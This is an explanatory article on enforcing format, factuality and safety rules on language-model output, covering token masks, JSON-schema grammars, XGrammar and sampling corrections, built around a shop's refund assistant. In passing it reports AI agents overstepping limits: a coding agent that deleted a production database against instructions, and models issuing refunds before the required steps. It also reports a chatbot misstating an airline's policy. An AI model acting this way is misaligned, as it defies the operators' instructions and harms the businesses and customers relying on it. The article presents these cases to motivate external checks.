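# Enforcing type, factuality and safety constraints on language-model generation

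## How a model generates text and where a rule can be applied

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies use these models to answer customers, fill in forms and write database queries, and increasingly to take actions such as sending an email or issuing a payment. All of these uses have rules, such as that an amount must be a number, a statement about the company's terms must match those terms, and one customer's address must not reach another customer. A policy is a set of such rules, declared separately from the model. A policy layer is software that holds a policy and enforces it on the model's computation, output or actions.

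Consider a shop whose refund assistant is a language model. The assistant chats with customers, looks up orders and can ask the shop's payment software to send money. The shop has declared four rules:

- the cents rule: the refund amount is a whole number of cents;
- the rulebook rule: what the assistant says about refunds agrees with the shop's rulebook;
- the privacy rule: the assistant never reveals another customer's data;
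- the approval rule: a refund above $200 needs approval.

Air Canada had to pay a customer after its chatbot broke something like the rulebook rule. The chatbot told the customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, which the airline did not allow. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts.

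### What counts as a policy

Not everyone uses "policy" in this sense. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, an IBM Research paper that accompanies a USENIX Security conference talk, found that the word's meaning varies by community. Security engineers mean access controls written in a formal language. Application developers mean constraints on the steps of an agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools) and checks on its output. AI researchers often mean norms of behaviour, such as not flattering the user, and in reinforcement learning the policy is the trained model itself. An access-control policy gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a user may open a file. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which Baracaldo co-wrote, adds that a policy for a generative system must also specify what the software logs when an output crosses a boundary and how it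 reports the violation.

Baracaldo thinks the confusion causes practical problems. Each community builds tools for its own kind of rule, but a single application has to obey several kinds at once, and these can conflict. For example, a ban on sending email conflicts with a duty to alert an emergency contact when a user threatens self-harm.

Baracaldo also distinguishes how exact a rule is from how firmly software can enforce it. The cents rule and the approval rule are exact, and an ordinary program can test them with the same result every time. The rule "Do not be sycophantic" has no deterministic test. Researchers are still working out what sycophancy is, and the known remedies work only some of the time, so enforcement has to rely on learned models, which make errors. The privacy rule falls between these two kinds. A program can search an answer for other customers' names, but a phrase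 like "the woman who returned the same kettle yesterday" may identify someone without naming her.

### One token at a time

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. At each step, the model takes the prompt (the instructions and the conversation) and the prefix (the text generated so far) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Prϵϵmpt* (2025), a paper on removing private data from prompts, sets out the standard definition, in which this computation is deterministic. A separate procedure then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one. The program appends that token to the prefix and runs the model again, until the chosen token is a special end marker.

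Constrained decoding acts at each step of this loop, after the model computes the probabilities and before the decoder chooses a token. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes a checker that receives the prefix and the vocabulary and tests, for each token, whether the prefix plus that token would still be acceptable. The checker returns a token mask, a list with a one for each accepted token and a zero for each rejected token. The decoder then sets the probability of every rejected token to zero and draws from the remaining tokens.

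Suppose the refund assistant has so far written `{"amount_cents": 45`, and suppose its vocabulary had only four tokens.

| Next token | Model's probability | Mask | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.` | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| `0` | 0.30 | 1 | 0.60 |
| `}` | 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 |
| `about` | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The most probable continuation is a decimal point, which would start a fraction of a cent. The mask removes it, along with `about`. The two remaining tokens have a combined probability of 0.50, so the decoder divides each by 0.50 and the column sums to one again. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give the general form. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(v) the model's probability for token v, then the new probability is

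q(v) = p(v) / (the sum of p(w) over all w in A)

for an allowed token, and zero for any other.

In this example, the cents rule still leaves the amount of the refund to the model. Choosing `}` ends the refund at 45 cents, and choosing `0` makes it at least $4.50. Both are whole numbers of cents, so the mask allows both, regardless of which one the customer is owed.

### Four places to apply a rule

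A policy layer can act at four points, one of which is token choice. The earliest is inside the network, where software can read or alter the activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Reading them can indicate what the text is about, and altering them can steer what the model generates next. Both require access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

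Applying a rule to token choice requires control of the generation loop. This method suits rules about form, such as the cents rule. Developers encounter it most often as schema-constrained output, where they declare the fields of an answer and the type of each.

A checker that runs on finished text can examine the whole statement. The rulebook rule has to be checked this way, because whether a sentence about refunds is true can depend on its last word. The checker reads the answer before the customer does, and may pass it, correct it, or discard it and have the model try again. Trying again can take a lot of computation. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) points out that the amount for a given input rises with the share of invalid answers. If nine answers in ten are invalid, the software needs ten attempts on average to get a valid one.

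The last point where a rule can be applied is the tool call, a model's request that software carry out an action. The model produces only the text of the request, and a different program moves the money. A checker placed between the two can compare the amount with 20,000 cents and look for a record of approval, regardless of what was said in the conversation. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with executable rules, calls this arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The rules accept the proposal, reject it with a reason, or narrow it.

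How often a model follows a rule can depend on where the rule is applied. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using a list of forbidden ones, on 194 Italian cards. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, complied on 34.0% of cards when it was not told the forbidden words. Stating the rule in the prompt raised this to 91.2%, and a token mask raised it to 98.5%. Steering the activations away from the forbidden concepts, without mentioning them in the prompt, raised it to only 55.7%. Almost all of the few failures under the mask were descriptions that gave away the target word itself, which the mask did not cover.

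### Prompts and training

Telling a model the rules or training it to follow them helps, often a great deal, but both methods work by changing the second column of the table above. *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompting, fine-tuning and reweighting, which alter how probable a token is, from a mask, which removes the token from the set that the decoder can emit. Without a mask, a forbidden token with a probability of one in a million will still turn up given enough conversations.

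In practice the odds are much worse than that. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) gave models an airline's policy in the prompt and ran each task four times. Of the 24 tasks that called for a refusal, GPT 5.4 handled 75% correctly in all four trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 95.8%. A better model fails less often, but an operator still knows only how often it follows the policy, not whether it will in a given case.

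Instructions also tend to fail more often when the model is already likely to break them. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, not to use a particular word, across 2,500 prompts and 40,000 samples. The model still used the word in 5% of samples when it had been an unlikely answer without the instruction, and in 44% when it had been a very likely one. In 27% of the prompts where the instruction failed, naming the word had made it more probable. It is unclear how far these results apply to much larger models.

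Other violations happen because the model lacks the facts it needs to apply a rule, and rewording the rule cannot fix that. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested 300 risky cases with those facts withheld. Adding an organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations from 286 to 122. The refund assistant has the same problem if nothing in its input indicates which customer a record belongs to, but a checker outside the model can look that up.

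Baracaldo calls relying on the prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement, and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Baracaldo accepts describing the rules to the model as guidance, but considers it a mistake to treat that description as a control when a program could check compliance instead.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tests a case close to the refund assistant. Its simulated company allows a refund only after the customer has declined a 30-day extension and then a service credit. All six models could retrieve this procedure, but when they had only the procedure to guide them, they paid the refund too early in 9 of 30 trials. Adding a check on the order of steps in front of the payment tool reduced early refunds to zero and raised the number of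 fully correct trials from 20 to 27 of 30. The company behind the paper sells a product of this kind, but a generic gateway achieved the best result. The company's own product completed 24 of 30 trials correctly with the same check and 25 without it, because some models did not recover after a refusal. Handschuh and colleagues also report cases in which a model alone did as well as, or better than, a model combined with rules.

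### Sound and complete checkers

An external check is only as reliable as the program that performs it, which can err in two ways. A checker is sound if it never accepts anything that breaks the rule, and complete if it never rejects anything that satisfies it.

A checker that enforces the privacy rule by searching answers for other customers' names is unsound, because it accepts "the buyer at 14 Mill Lane had the same fault", which reveals an address. If the shop replaces it with one that rejects any answer containing a personal name, the new checker is incomplete, because it rejects "Thank you, Ms Okafor" even when the answer is addressed to Ms Okafor. It is also still unsound, because it accepts the answer containing the address. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

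Incompleteness is easy to overlook because an over-strict checker looks safe. One card in the Taboo study forbade the phrase "per la miseria". The software that built the mask extracted "per" and "la" (Italian for "for" and "the") as forbidden stems and banned every token that shared a beginning with them. Candussio and colleagues counted 2,171 banned tokens, including common prepositions and articles. An over-strict checker can also block valid actions. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, a set of Python checks that read only the arguments of a tool call. With ToolGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused correctly on all 24 tasks that called for refusal, one more than before, but its reliable successes on the 26 tasks that required an action fell from 13 to 5.

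### Checking unfinished text

A token mask needs a checker that determines whether a partial text can be continued into a valid one. An ordinary validator checks only whether the text is valid as it stands, so it rejects `{"amount_cents": 45` because the closing brace is missing. Almost every prefix of a valid answer would fail in the same way, and a mask built from such a validator would block generation at the first token.

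*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a prefix with this property completable. One example is `1 + myString`, which adds a number to a piece of text. A type checker would probably reject it as a complete program, but it can still become `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers. A decoder that rejected the prefix at `myString` would rule out this correct program.

The guarantee rests on two properties, which Alpay and Senturk prove for grammars. Every token the mask allows leaves the prefix completable, and the mask allows the end marker only when the text is already valid. Any answer that reaches the end marker therefore satisfies the rule. These properties do not ensure that an answer will reach it. The assistant could keep adding digits to the refund amount, with each prefix completable, until it hits a length limit and leaves an invalid fragment.

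Deciding whether a partial text can still be completed into a valid one (completability) can be far harder than validating a finished text. Nagy and colleagues note that completability is undecidable in general, even for some rules that a program can easily check on a finished text. Practical checkers therefore approximate. An unsound prefix checker lets generation continue from a prefix that has no valid completion, which wastes work, but a sound check on the finished text still rejects the bad answer. An incomplete prefix checker can cut off a good answer, which no later check can recover.

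For rules about meaning, completability may also be too weak to be useful. "You can claim a refund within 90 days" may be false under the shop's rulebook, but adding "only if the item is faulty" may make it true. Nearly every prefix has some true completion, so a mask for the rulebook rule would forbid almost nothing. The privacy rule is different because no continuation can remove another customer's address once it is in the text.

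## Guaranteeing the format of an answer: JSON schemas and grammars

For rules about format, a program can usually decide exactly whether a partial answer can still be completed into a valid one, and fast enough to keep up with the model. The large model providers now offer this enforcement as a standard feature, usually for JSON, a plain-text notation in which braces enclose named fields and square brackets enclose lists. OpenAI's first version, JSON mode, made valid JSON more likely but did not guarantee which fields it would contain. In August 2024 the company added a guarantee that outputs follow a schema the developer chooses (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024). Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) describes the same guarantee for Google's models.

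Valid JSON is of little use to a payment program if it has the wrong fields, so a schema specifies which fields the answer should have. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested models on 100 instructions, each with a schema and a correct answer. Every model did significantly better with a grammar built from the schema than with a general JSON grammar, and better with the general grammar than with no constraint.

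### From a schema to a token mask

Suppose the refund assistant has to send the payment software an amount and a reason. The shop declares the two fields in JSON Schema, the standard language for such declarations:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "amount_cents": {"type": "integer"},
    "reason": {"enum": ["faulty", "late"]}
  },
  "required": ["amount_cents", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
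}
```

The keyword `enum` lists the permitted values, `required` makes both fields compulsory, and the last keyword forbids any others. Software then translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generate every valid text and nothing else. With a fixed order and fixed spacing, three rules are enough:

```
REFUND   →  {"amount_cents": INTEGER, "reason": REASON}
INTEGER  →  an optional minus sign, then 0, or a digit from 1 to 9 and any further digits
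REASON   →  "faulty" or "late"
```

The checker derives each token mask from these rules. The table follows three successive steps with a vocabulary of nine tokens.

| Prefix | Allowed | Forbidden | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"amount_cents": ` | `-` `0` `450` | `.` `"` `, "` `}` `re` `reason` | `450` |
| `{"amount_cents": 450` | `0` `450` `, "` | `-` `.` `"` `}` `re` `reason` | `, "` |
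| `{"amount_cents": 450, "` | `re` `reason` | `-` `0` `450` `.` `"` `, "` `}` | `reason` |

In the first step, the mask forbids a quotation mark, so the model cannot write the amount as text. In the second, it forbids the closing brace because the reason is still missing. In the third, the model can choose only how to split the word "reason" into tokens. The first row allows a minus sign because the schema doesn't rule out negative amounts, so a refund of minus 450 cents would be valid.

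Programmers could declare such constraints before the providers offered them. *Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) introduced LMQL, a language in which a prompt contains named gaps for the model to fill and a `where` clause restricts what may go into them. For the refund, the programmer could write `REASON in ["faulty", "late"]` beside the prompt, and LMQL would derive the token masks. In the paper's example, the gap must contain "Stephen Hawking" and the model has already written "Steph". The mask then allows only tokens that match the start of "en Hawking", and the model can split that remaining text into tokens in any way.

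LMQL also accepts conditions on text the model has yet to write, but it cannot always compute an exact mask for them. Its masks never forbid a token that could still lead to a valid answer, but they may allow one that cannot, so the software sometimes has to go back and try again. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call never forbidding a usable token "soundness", because they apply the word to the verdict "this token is forbidden", but for a checker that accepts or rejects text, the same property is completeness.

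### Why nesting needs memory

A finite-state machine is enough to check the refund schema. It has a fixed number of states, such as "inside the amount" or "before the name of the second field", and each character it reads moves it from one state to the next. Regular expressions, a common notation for search patterns, describe exactly the texts that these machines can recognise. Outlines, a popular open-source library, turns a schema into a regular expression and then into a finite-state machine, as Chavan (2026) describes in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*. Because the number of states is fixed, software can compute the token mask for each state in advance and look it up during generation.

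A finite-state machine can no longer check the format if structures can nest to any depth. Suppose an order may contain bundles, which may contain further bundles, each in its own square brackets. After three opening brackets, the text needs exactly three closing ones. A machine with 100 states that reads 101 opening brackets must have been in the same state after two different numbers of them, say 40 and 70. It treats both cases the same way from then on, so it either wrongly accepts 40 closing brackets after 70 opening ones or wrongly rejects 40 closing brackets after 40 opening ones.

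A pushdown automaton solves this with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. The automaton adds an entry when it enters a nested structure and removes the entry when it leaves, so the stack records everything that is still open. But a stack can grow without limit. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) point out in *XGrammar* that the number of possible situations is therefore infinite, so no software can prepare a mask for each one. The obvious alternative is to test the whole vocabulary at every step, which for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, means about 128,000 tokens. An unoptimised parser took about 66 milliseconds to do this for one mask, while the 8-billion-parameter version of the model needs only about 6 milliseconds to generate a token on an Nvidia H100.

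### Sorting the vocabulary in advance

XGrammar, the open-source engine that Dong and colleagues built, avoids most of this work because the full stack rarely matters. Suppose the model is in the middle of a text value:

- The token `kettle` is always acceptable, whatever surrounds the value.
- A backslash followed by `q` is never acceptable, because JSON has no such code.
- The token `"]`, which closes the text and then a list, depends on the context. It is valid if the text stands in a list and invalid if it stands directly in an object.

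XGrammar sorts the vocabulary into these three groups once for every position in the grammar and stores the result. During generation, it looks up the stored groups and consults the full stack only for the context-dependent tokens. With Llama 3.1 and a general JSON grammar, 1,134 tokens were context-dependent. XGrammar reduced that number to 120 by working out which characters can ever follow each rule and rejecting tokens that break these limits in advance. For example, a letter can never directly follow a closing quotation mark in JSON. Together with some simplifications of the automaton, these measures cut the time per mask from 66 milliseconds to 0.018 milliseconds.

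The rest of the mask is computed on the CPU while the GPU computes the next token's probabilities. Both calculations depend only on the prefix, so neither has to wait for the other, and the mask adds almost no delay if it is ready before the probabilities are.

### Schemas that change with the tool

XGrammar does its sorting before generation starts, which suits a shop with one fixed schema. An assistant with tools mostly writes free text and has to follow a schema only when it calls a tool. Each tool has its own schema, and the set of tools can change between requests, for instance because staff have access to tools that customers don't. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the engine for such assistants.

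The new engine switches grammars when the model calls a tool. Each call begins with a short tag containing the tool's name, and the developer registers each tag with the grammar for that tool's arguments. The model writes free text while the engine checks for all the tags at once. When the refund tool's tag appears, the engine applies the refund grammar until the arguments are complete, then allows free text again. The model still decides whether to call a tool.

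XGrammar-2 stores masks for parts of grammars so that it can reuse them when the set of tools changes. It identifies each part by a fingerprint computed from its structure, so two tools with the same kind of date field can share the stored masks. If different text can follow that part in the new grammar, the software rechecks only the tokens that this could affect. Li and colleagues simulated 100 requests, each with tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar recurred, but with 100 tools per request the software could reuse 79.9% of the parts.

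The engine also compiles on demand, computing the stored groups for a position only when generation first reaches it. It can prepare a few slow ones earlier, while the model reads the prompt. Compiling on demand mostly moves work from preparation to generation. On a collection of about 11,000 schemas, it cut the preparation time from 4,960 to 612 milliseconds but raised the time per mask from 0.05 to 0.72 milliseconds. Sharing parts and handling repeated elements compactly then reduced these times to 5 and 0.13 milliseconds.

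| Engine and measurement | Hardware | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar: time per mask, general JSON grammar | AMD Ryzen 9 7950X, Nvidia RTX 4090 | Best of the existing libraries | Under 0.04 ms, over 100 times faster |
| XGrammar: time per token, Llama 3.1 8B with a schema | AMD EPYC 7R13, Nvidia H100 | No constraint | 6.3 ms against 6.2 ms |
| XGrammar-2: compiling grammars for tool calls | AMD EPYC 9654, one thread | XGrammar | About 10 ms against more than 1,000 ms |
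| XGrammar-2: output of Llama 3.1 8B, batch of 128 requests | Intel Xeon 8470Q, Nvidia RTX 5090 | XGrammar | 1,938 tokens per second against 738 |

On the RTX 5090, XGrammar-2 stayed within 6% of the unconstrained speed. Its advantage over XGrammar depends on the load and was small with one request at a time, at 96 tokens per second against 83. These measurements come from the developers, but Chavan's separate test supports the figures for the original XGrammar. In that test, XGrammar compiled schemas in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema on average and slowed four of the five models by 9 to 13%.

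### What a provider promises

A company using a provider's model can't see the grammar engine and has to rely on the provider's documentation. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes two guarantees for Claude models. One makes the model's reply follow a schema, and the other, strict tool use, covers the tool name and arguments in a tool call. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. Without strict mode, the model might send "two" or "2" as text, but with it the tool always receives the number 2.

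The refund schema above uses only features of JSON Schema that Anthropic supports, which include the basic types, lists of permitted values and required fields. Anthropic does not support recursive schemas, so the shop could not declare bundles nested to unlimited depth. It also does not support limits on text length or number size, and returns an error if a request contains one.

The last restriction would affect the shop at once, because the shop would need a minimum of 1 to rule out negative refunds and perhaps a maximum of 20,000 for refunds that need no approval. The method itself could enforce these limits, since the whole numbers from 1 to 20,000 form a finite list, which a finite-state machine can recognise. For a short range, a developer can list every allowed value in the schema, as Anthropic does in one example with 1 to 10 passengers. For longer ranges, most of Anthropic's client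 libraries move the limit from the schema to the field's description, where the model reads it as an instruction. Some then test the finished reply against the original schema. One of the TypeScript helpers skips that test, so a developer who uses it without adding a check relies on the model to follow the instruction.

Even for supported features, the guarantee has exceptions. If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence and the reply may not match the schema. If the reply reaches the token limit, it is cut off and the JSON may be incomplete. In both cases the reply includes a stop reason that signals the problem, which the shop's software should check before reading the amount. The model may also return a permitted value with the wrong capitalization, such as "Conversation Topic 3" when the schema lists "Conversation topic 3", without any such signal. The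 checker is unsound here, and Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when comparing values.

New schemas also take time to compile. AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*, the documentation for Amazon's service that hosts Claude and other models, warns that the first request with a new schema can take about 90 seconds. The service then keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours. Anthropic stops compiling after 180 seconds and accepts at most 20 strict tools and 24 optional fields per request. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, because the grammar has to cover texts with and without that field.

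### Why a schema rules out citations

For the rulebook rule, the shop might want to use Anthropic's citations feature as well. It splits the shop's rulebook into sentences and returns the reply as a series of text blocks, which can include pointers to their source sentences. Anthropic's *Citations* guarantees that every pointer leads to a real place in the documents, but the text there may not support the claim.

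The shop cannot request schema output and citations together. Anthropic and AWS both state that such a request returns an error. Anthropic explains that citations must be placed between passages of text, and a strict schema leaves no room for them. The model writes its citations into the output in a special notation, which Anthropic's software later extracts. After `"amount_cents": 450`, the refund grammar allows only more digits or a comma, so the mask would block the start of a citation. If the grammar did allow one, the output would no longer be JSON.

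The current version of Anthropic's *Citations* suggests omitting the schema. The developer asks for one line per field, such as `amount_cents: 450`, with a citation for each line, and ordinary code turns the lines into structured data. The API doesn't guarantee a value or a citation for any field, so the code has to check for both. The shop gets its sources this way, but the mask no longer enforces the cents rule.

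The conflict comes from how Anthropic encodes citations, but a schema can still hold a simple reference to a source. The shop could number the sentences of a short rulebook and add a `rule_number` field that accepts only those numbers. The mask would then ensure that every refund comes with the number of an existing sentence, but not that the sentence justifies the refund.

### Well-formed and wrong

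Chavan scored format and content separately for five small open models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks. Without a constraint, between 78.6% and 100% of a model's answers matched the schema, and with either Outlines or XGrammar all of them did. Content improved as well where the only fault had been the format. On a task that involved reading a receipt, two models had written prices as text and scored zero. Under the mask they wrote numbers, and the numbers were right. (Masking can also alter an answer in less welcome ways, which is a separate effect.)

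The mask did not fix other errors. One task called for a web search and an email, but Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, requested only the search, with or without the mask. The schema accepted this because it required at least one call. A stricter schema could require two, but the mask would only force the model to add a second call, without ensuring that its content was right. Llama 3.2 1B produced both calls under XGrammar, with every required field present, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

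The larger models that Li and colleagues tested made fewer such mistakes. With XGrammar-2, every tool call matched its schema, and the share of correct calls by Llama 3.1 70B rose from 45.6% to 86.4%, mainly because malformed calls disappeared.

LMQL's developers had already run into this problem in 2022. They gave GPT-J 6B, an early open model, a puzzle about a painter who sells eight pictures at $60 and four at $30 in one month, and twice as much in the next. The second month's sales are $1,200, but the model, constrained to answer with an integer, gave 480. The refund assistant can fail the same way, because its mask accepts any whole number of cents. The schema contains nothing about the order, so only a comparison with the shop's records can catch a wrong amount.

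## What ruling out tokens does to the rest of the answer

Ruling out a token also changes what the model writes next. Suppose the shop renames one of its permitted refund reasons, so that the `reason` field accepts "delivered late" or "faulty". A customer reports that a kettle arrived on time with a cracked lid. Without a mask, the model would usually write "delivered broken", which is true but not a permitted reason.

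Suppose the model starts with `delivered` 90% of the time and `faulty` 10% of the time. After `delivered`, it continues with `late`, the only valid ending, just 1% of the time. After `faulty`, it reaches a valid ending 90% of the time, usually by stopping there. The mask allows both first tokens because each can begin a permitted reason, so `delivered` keeps its 90% probability. The mask then allows only `late` after `delivered`, so 90% of answers give the false reason "delivered late".

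The shop could instead let the model write 1,000 answers freely and throw away the invalid ones. About 900 would start with A, of which 9 would be valid, and about 100 with B, of which 90 would be valid. About 9% of the 99 valid answers would start with A.

### Two ways of rescaling

Throwing away invalid answers gives the model's own distribution restricted to valid answers. If p(x) is the probability that the model freely writes the whole answer x, the restricted probability of a valid x is

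target(x) = p(x) / (the sum of p(y) over all valid answers y)

and zero for an invalid one. A mask rescales at every step instead. If Z₁ is the combined probability of the tokens it allows at the first step, Z₂ at the second, and so on, then a valid answer of n tokens has the probability

masked(x) = p(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

The target distribution divides the probability of every valid answer by the same number, which preserves their relative probabilities. Masking can change them, because it divides each answer's probability by a number that depends on the answer's path. That number is smallest where the mask removed the most probability.

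| Reason | Without a mask | With a mask | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delivered late" | 0.009 | 0.009 / 0.01 = 0.90 | 0.009 / 0.099 = 0.09 |
| "faulty" | 0.090 | 0.090 / 0.9 = 0.10 | 0.090 / 0.099 = 0.91 |

The effect also appears in real models. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, asked the open model Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it gets right about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings that begin with 1. Under the mask, only 30% of the answers ended in 1, because the model started with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only 00000.

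Park and colleagues also point out that, to match the target, the decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from that token, would produce a valid answer. They call this chance expected future grammaticality. In the kettle example it is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B, but a mask treats any chance above zero as 1. Computing the chance exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all valid endings, and running the neural network to get each one.

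Common ways to speed up generation don't remove the distortion. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a broad class of such decoders, when combined with a grammar, still samples from the masked distribution.

If the model would almost always write a valid answer anyway, every Z is close to 1 and the two formulas nearly agree. So it helps to describe the format in the prompt even when a mask enforces it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) excluded masking without format instructions from their experiments in *The Format Tax* because it produced incoherent text.

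### Earlier repairs

Throwing away invalid answers is exact but slow when most attempts fail. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, uses each attempt to improve its estimates of how likely each token is to lead to a valid answer. It starts with an ordinary mask and an estimate of 1 for every allowed token. After each answer, it goes back along the path and subtracts the probability of the masked tokens from the estimates. In the kettle example, a first answer of "delivered late" lowers the estimate for A from 1 to 0.01, which cuts A's probability on the next attempt from 90% to about 8%.

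ASAp's estimates converge on the true values, but convergence can be slow because a real grammar has an enormous number of paths. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 answers for each of 36 problems with Mistral-7B, and on some problems the distribution had barely improved by the end. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct answers and the mask produced 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 and the mask produced 363. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 16.6 seconds per answer for ASAp on similar problems and 3.0 seconds for a mask. With a full grammar for the database language SQL, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one query.

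Sequential Monte Carlo, which Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) applied to language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, works on several partial answers at once, called particles. At each step the software does three things:

1. It extends every particle by one token, usually under a mask.
2. It multiplies the particle's weight by the share of probability that the mask left, the Z of the formula above.
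3. It redraws the particles in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear.

With ten particles, the kettle example would typically start with nine copies of A and one of B. By the end of the value, each A has a weight of 0.01 and the B has 0.9, so B has 91% of the total weight, which is the correct share. But in 35% of runs (0.9 to the tenth power) no particle starts with B, and reweighting cannot bring back an answer that no particle contains. More particles reduce this risk, but each one requires generating another answer.

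Correcting the weights has improved accuracy moderately. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) used ten particles on tasks including database queries and planning goals. The correction raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on database queries from 55.9% to 59.7% and made no significant difference on planning goals. The particles helped more by allowing checks that are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. Simulating the plan for each particle, together with the other corrections, raised accuracy on planning goals from 8.6% to 41.9%.

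### Tractable proposals

Sequential Monte Carlo needs many particles when the distribution that proposes the next token is poor, as with a plain mask, which proposes A nine times out of ten. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) build a better proposal from a simpler model, for which software can add up the probabilities of all valid endings exactly. The method has five steps.

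1. The software turns the constraint into a finite-state machine and stores it as matrices, so that a GPU can process the whole vocabulary at once.
2. Working backwards from the token limit, it finds the states from which a valid ending still fits into the remaining tokens. A mask based on these states forbids any token that leads elsewhere. A model that keeps adding digits to a refund amount would therefore have to close the brace in time.
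3. A hidden Markov model learns to imitate the language model from 2 million of its outputs. This is a much cruder generator, with a fixed number of internal states, and its next token depends only on the current state.
4. The software pairs each state of this imitation with each state of the machine. Since nothing earlier in the text matters, one backward pass gives the total probability of all valid endings from every pair.
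5. At each token, the decoder combines the language model's probability p(v) with h(v), the imitation's probability of the same token given that the answer ends up valid. The proposal is proportional to p(v)^w × h(v)^(1−w), where the developer tunes w between 0 and 1. The particle weights then correct for the imitation's errors.

The first two steps also work alone, as a mask that respects the token limit. Dang and colleagues compared this mask and the full method with a plain mask, using sequential Monte Carlo for all three. On 500 questions from Spider, a collection of database questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered the following percentages correctly:

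| Particles | Plain mask | Mask that respects the limit | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| 4 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

With a single particle there is nothing to redraw, and the imitation's errors go uncorrected.

The second experiment used 1,000 tool-call tasks with a limit of 128 tokens. With a plain mask and four particles, only 95.3% of the JSON outputs met the schema, and 16 particles hardly helped. Both new methods reached 100%. The full method got 70.5% of the calls right with four particles, slightly more than the 69.7% the plain mask got with 16. In a third test, GPT-2 Large wrote sentences containing given keywords, and the full method again needed fewer particles than the plain mask.

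The mask that respects the limit slowed generation only slightly, to 1.10 times the unconstrained time, compared with 1.08 for the plain mask. The full method took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long as unconstrained generation, depending on the size of the imitation. The imitation also had to be trained once per language model, which took two to five GPU hours. With eight particles on Spider, the full method did a tenth of a percentage point better than the mask that respects the limit. Both methods also need a constraint that a finite-state machine can represent, which excludes nesting of unlimited depth.

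Özgü and colleagues estimate the chance of a valid ending with less computation. Their tool, SHIM, trains a small classifier on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to predict from the parser's current state how likely the answer is to be valid. The decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. Even rough predictions help. In the kettle example, predictions of 0.02 for A and 0.8 for B would reduce A's share to 18%.

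The simplest full version of SHIM followed the target distribution at least as closely as the mask did on 12 of 14 grammars for a programming task. It averaged 2.5 seconds per answer, less than the mask, probably because it didn't stray into long answers. Results were mixed on four database queries. Özgü and colleagues measured closeness to the model's own probabilities, which does not establish that the answers were correct more often.

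An operator who can train the model can also teach it to prefer valid answers. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which improved masked decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks without slowing generation. On two of the tasks, it matched or beat sampling methods that generated ten times as much text.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

A broader complaint is that structured output makes models reason worse. In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that reasoning performance fell substantially when models had to answer in formats such as JSON or XML, and fell further under stricter requirements, as Fan (2026) recounts in *Capacity, Not Format*. Many researchers attributed this to the token mask, but a comparison with free text does not isolate the mask's effect, because asking for JSON also changes the prompt and often the amount of reasoning the model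 writes down.

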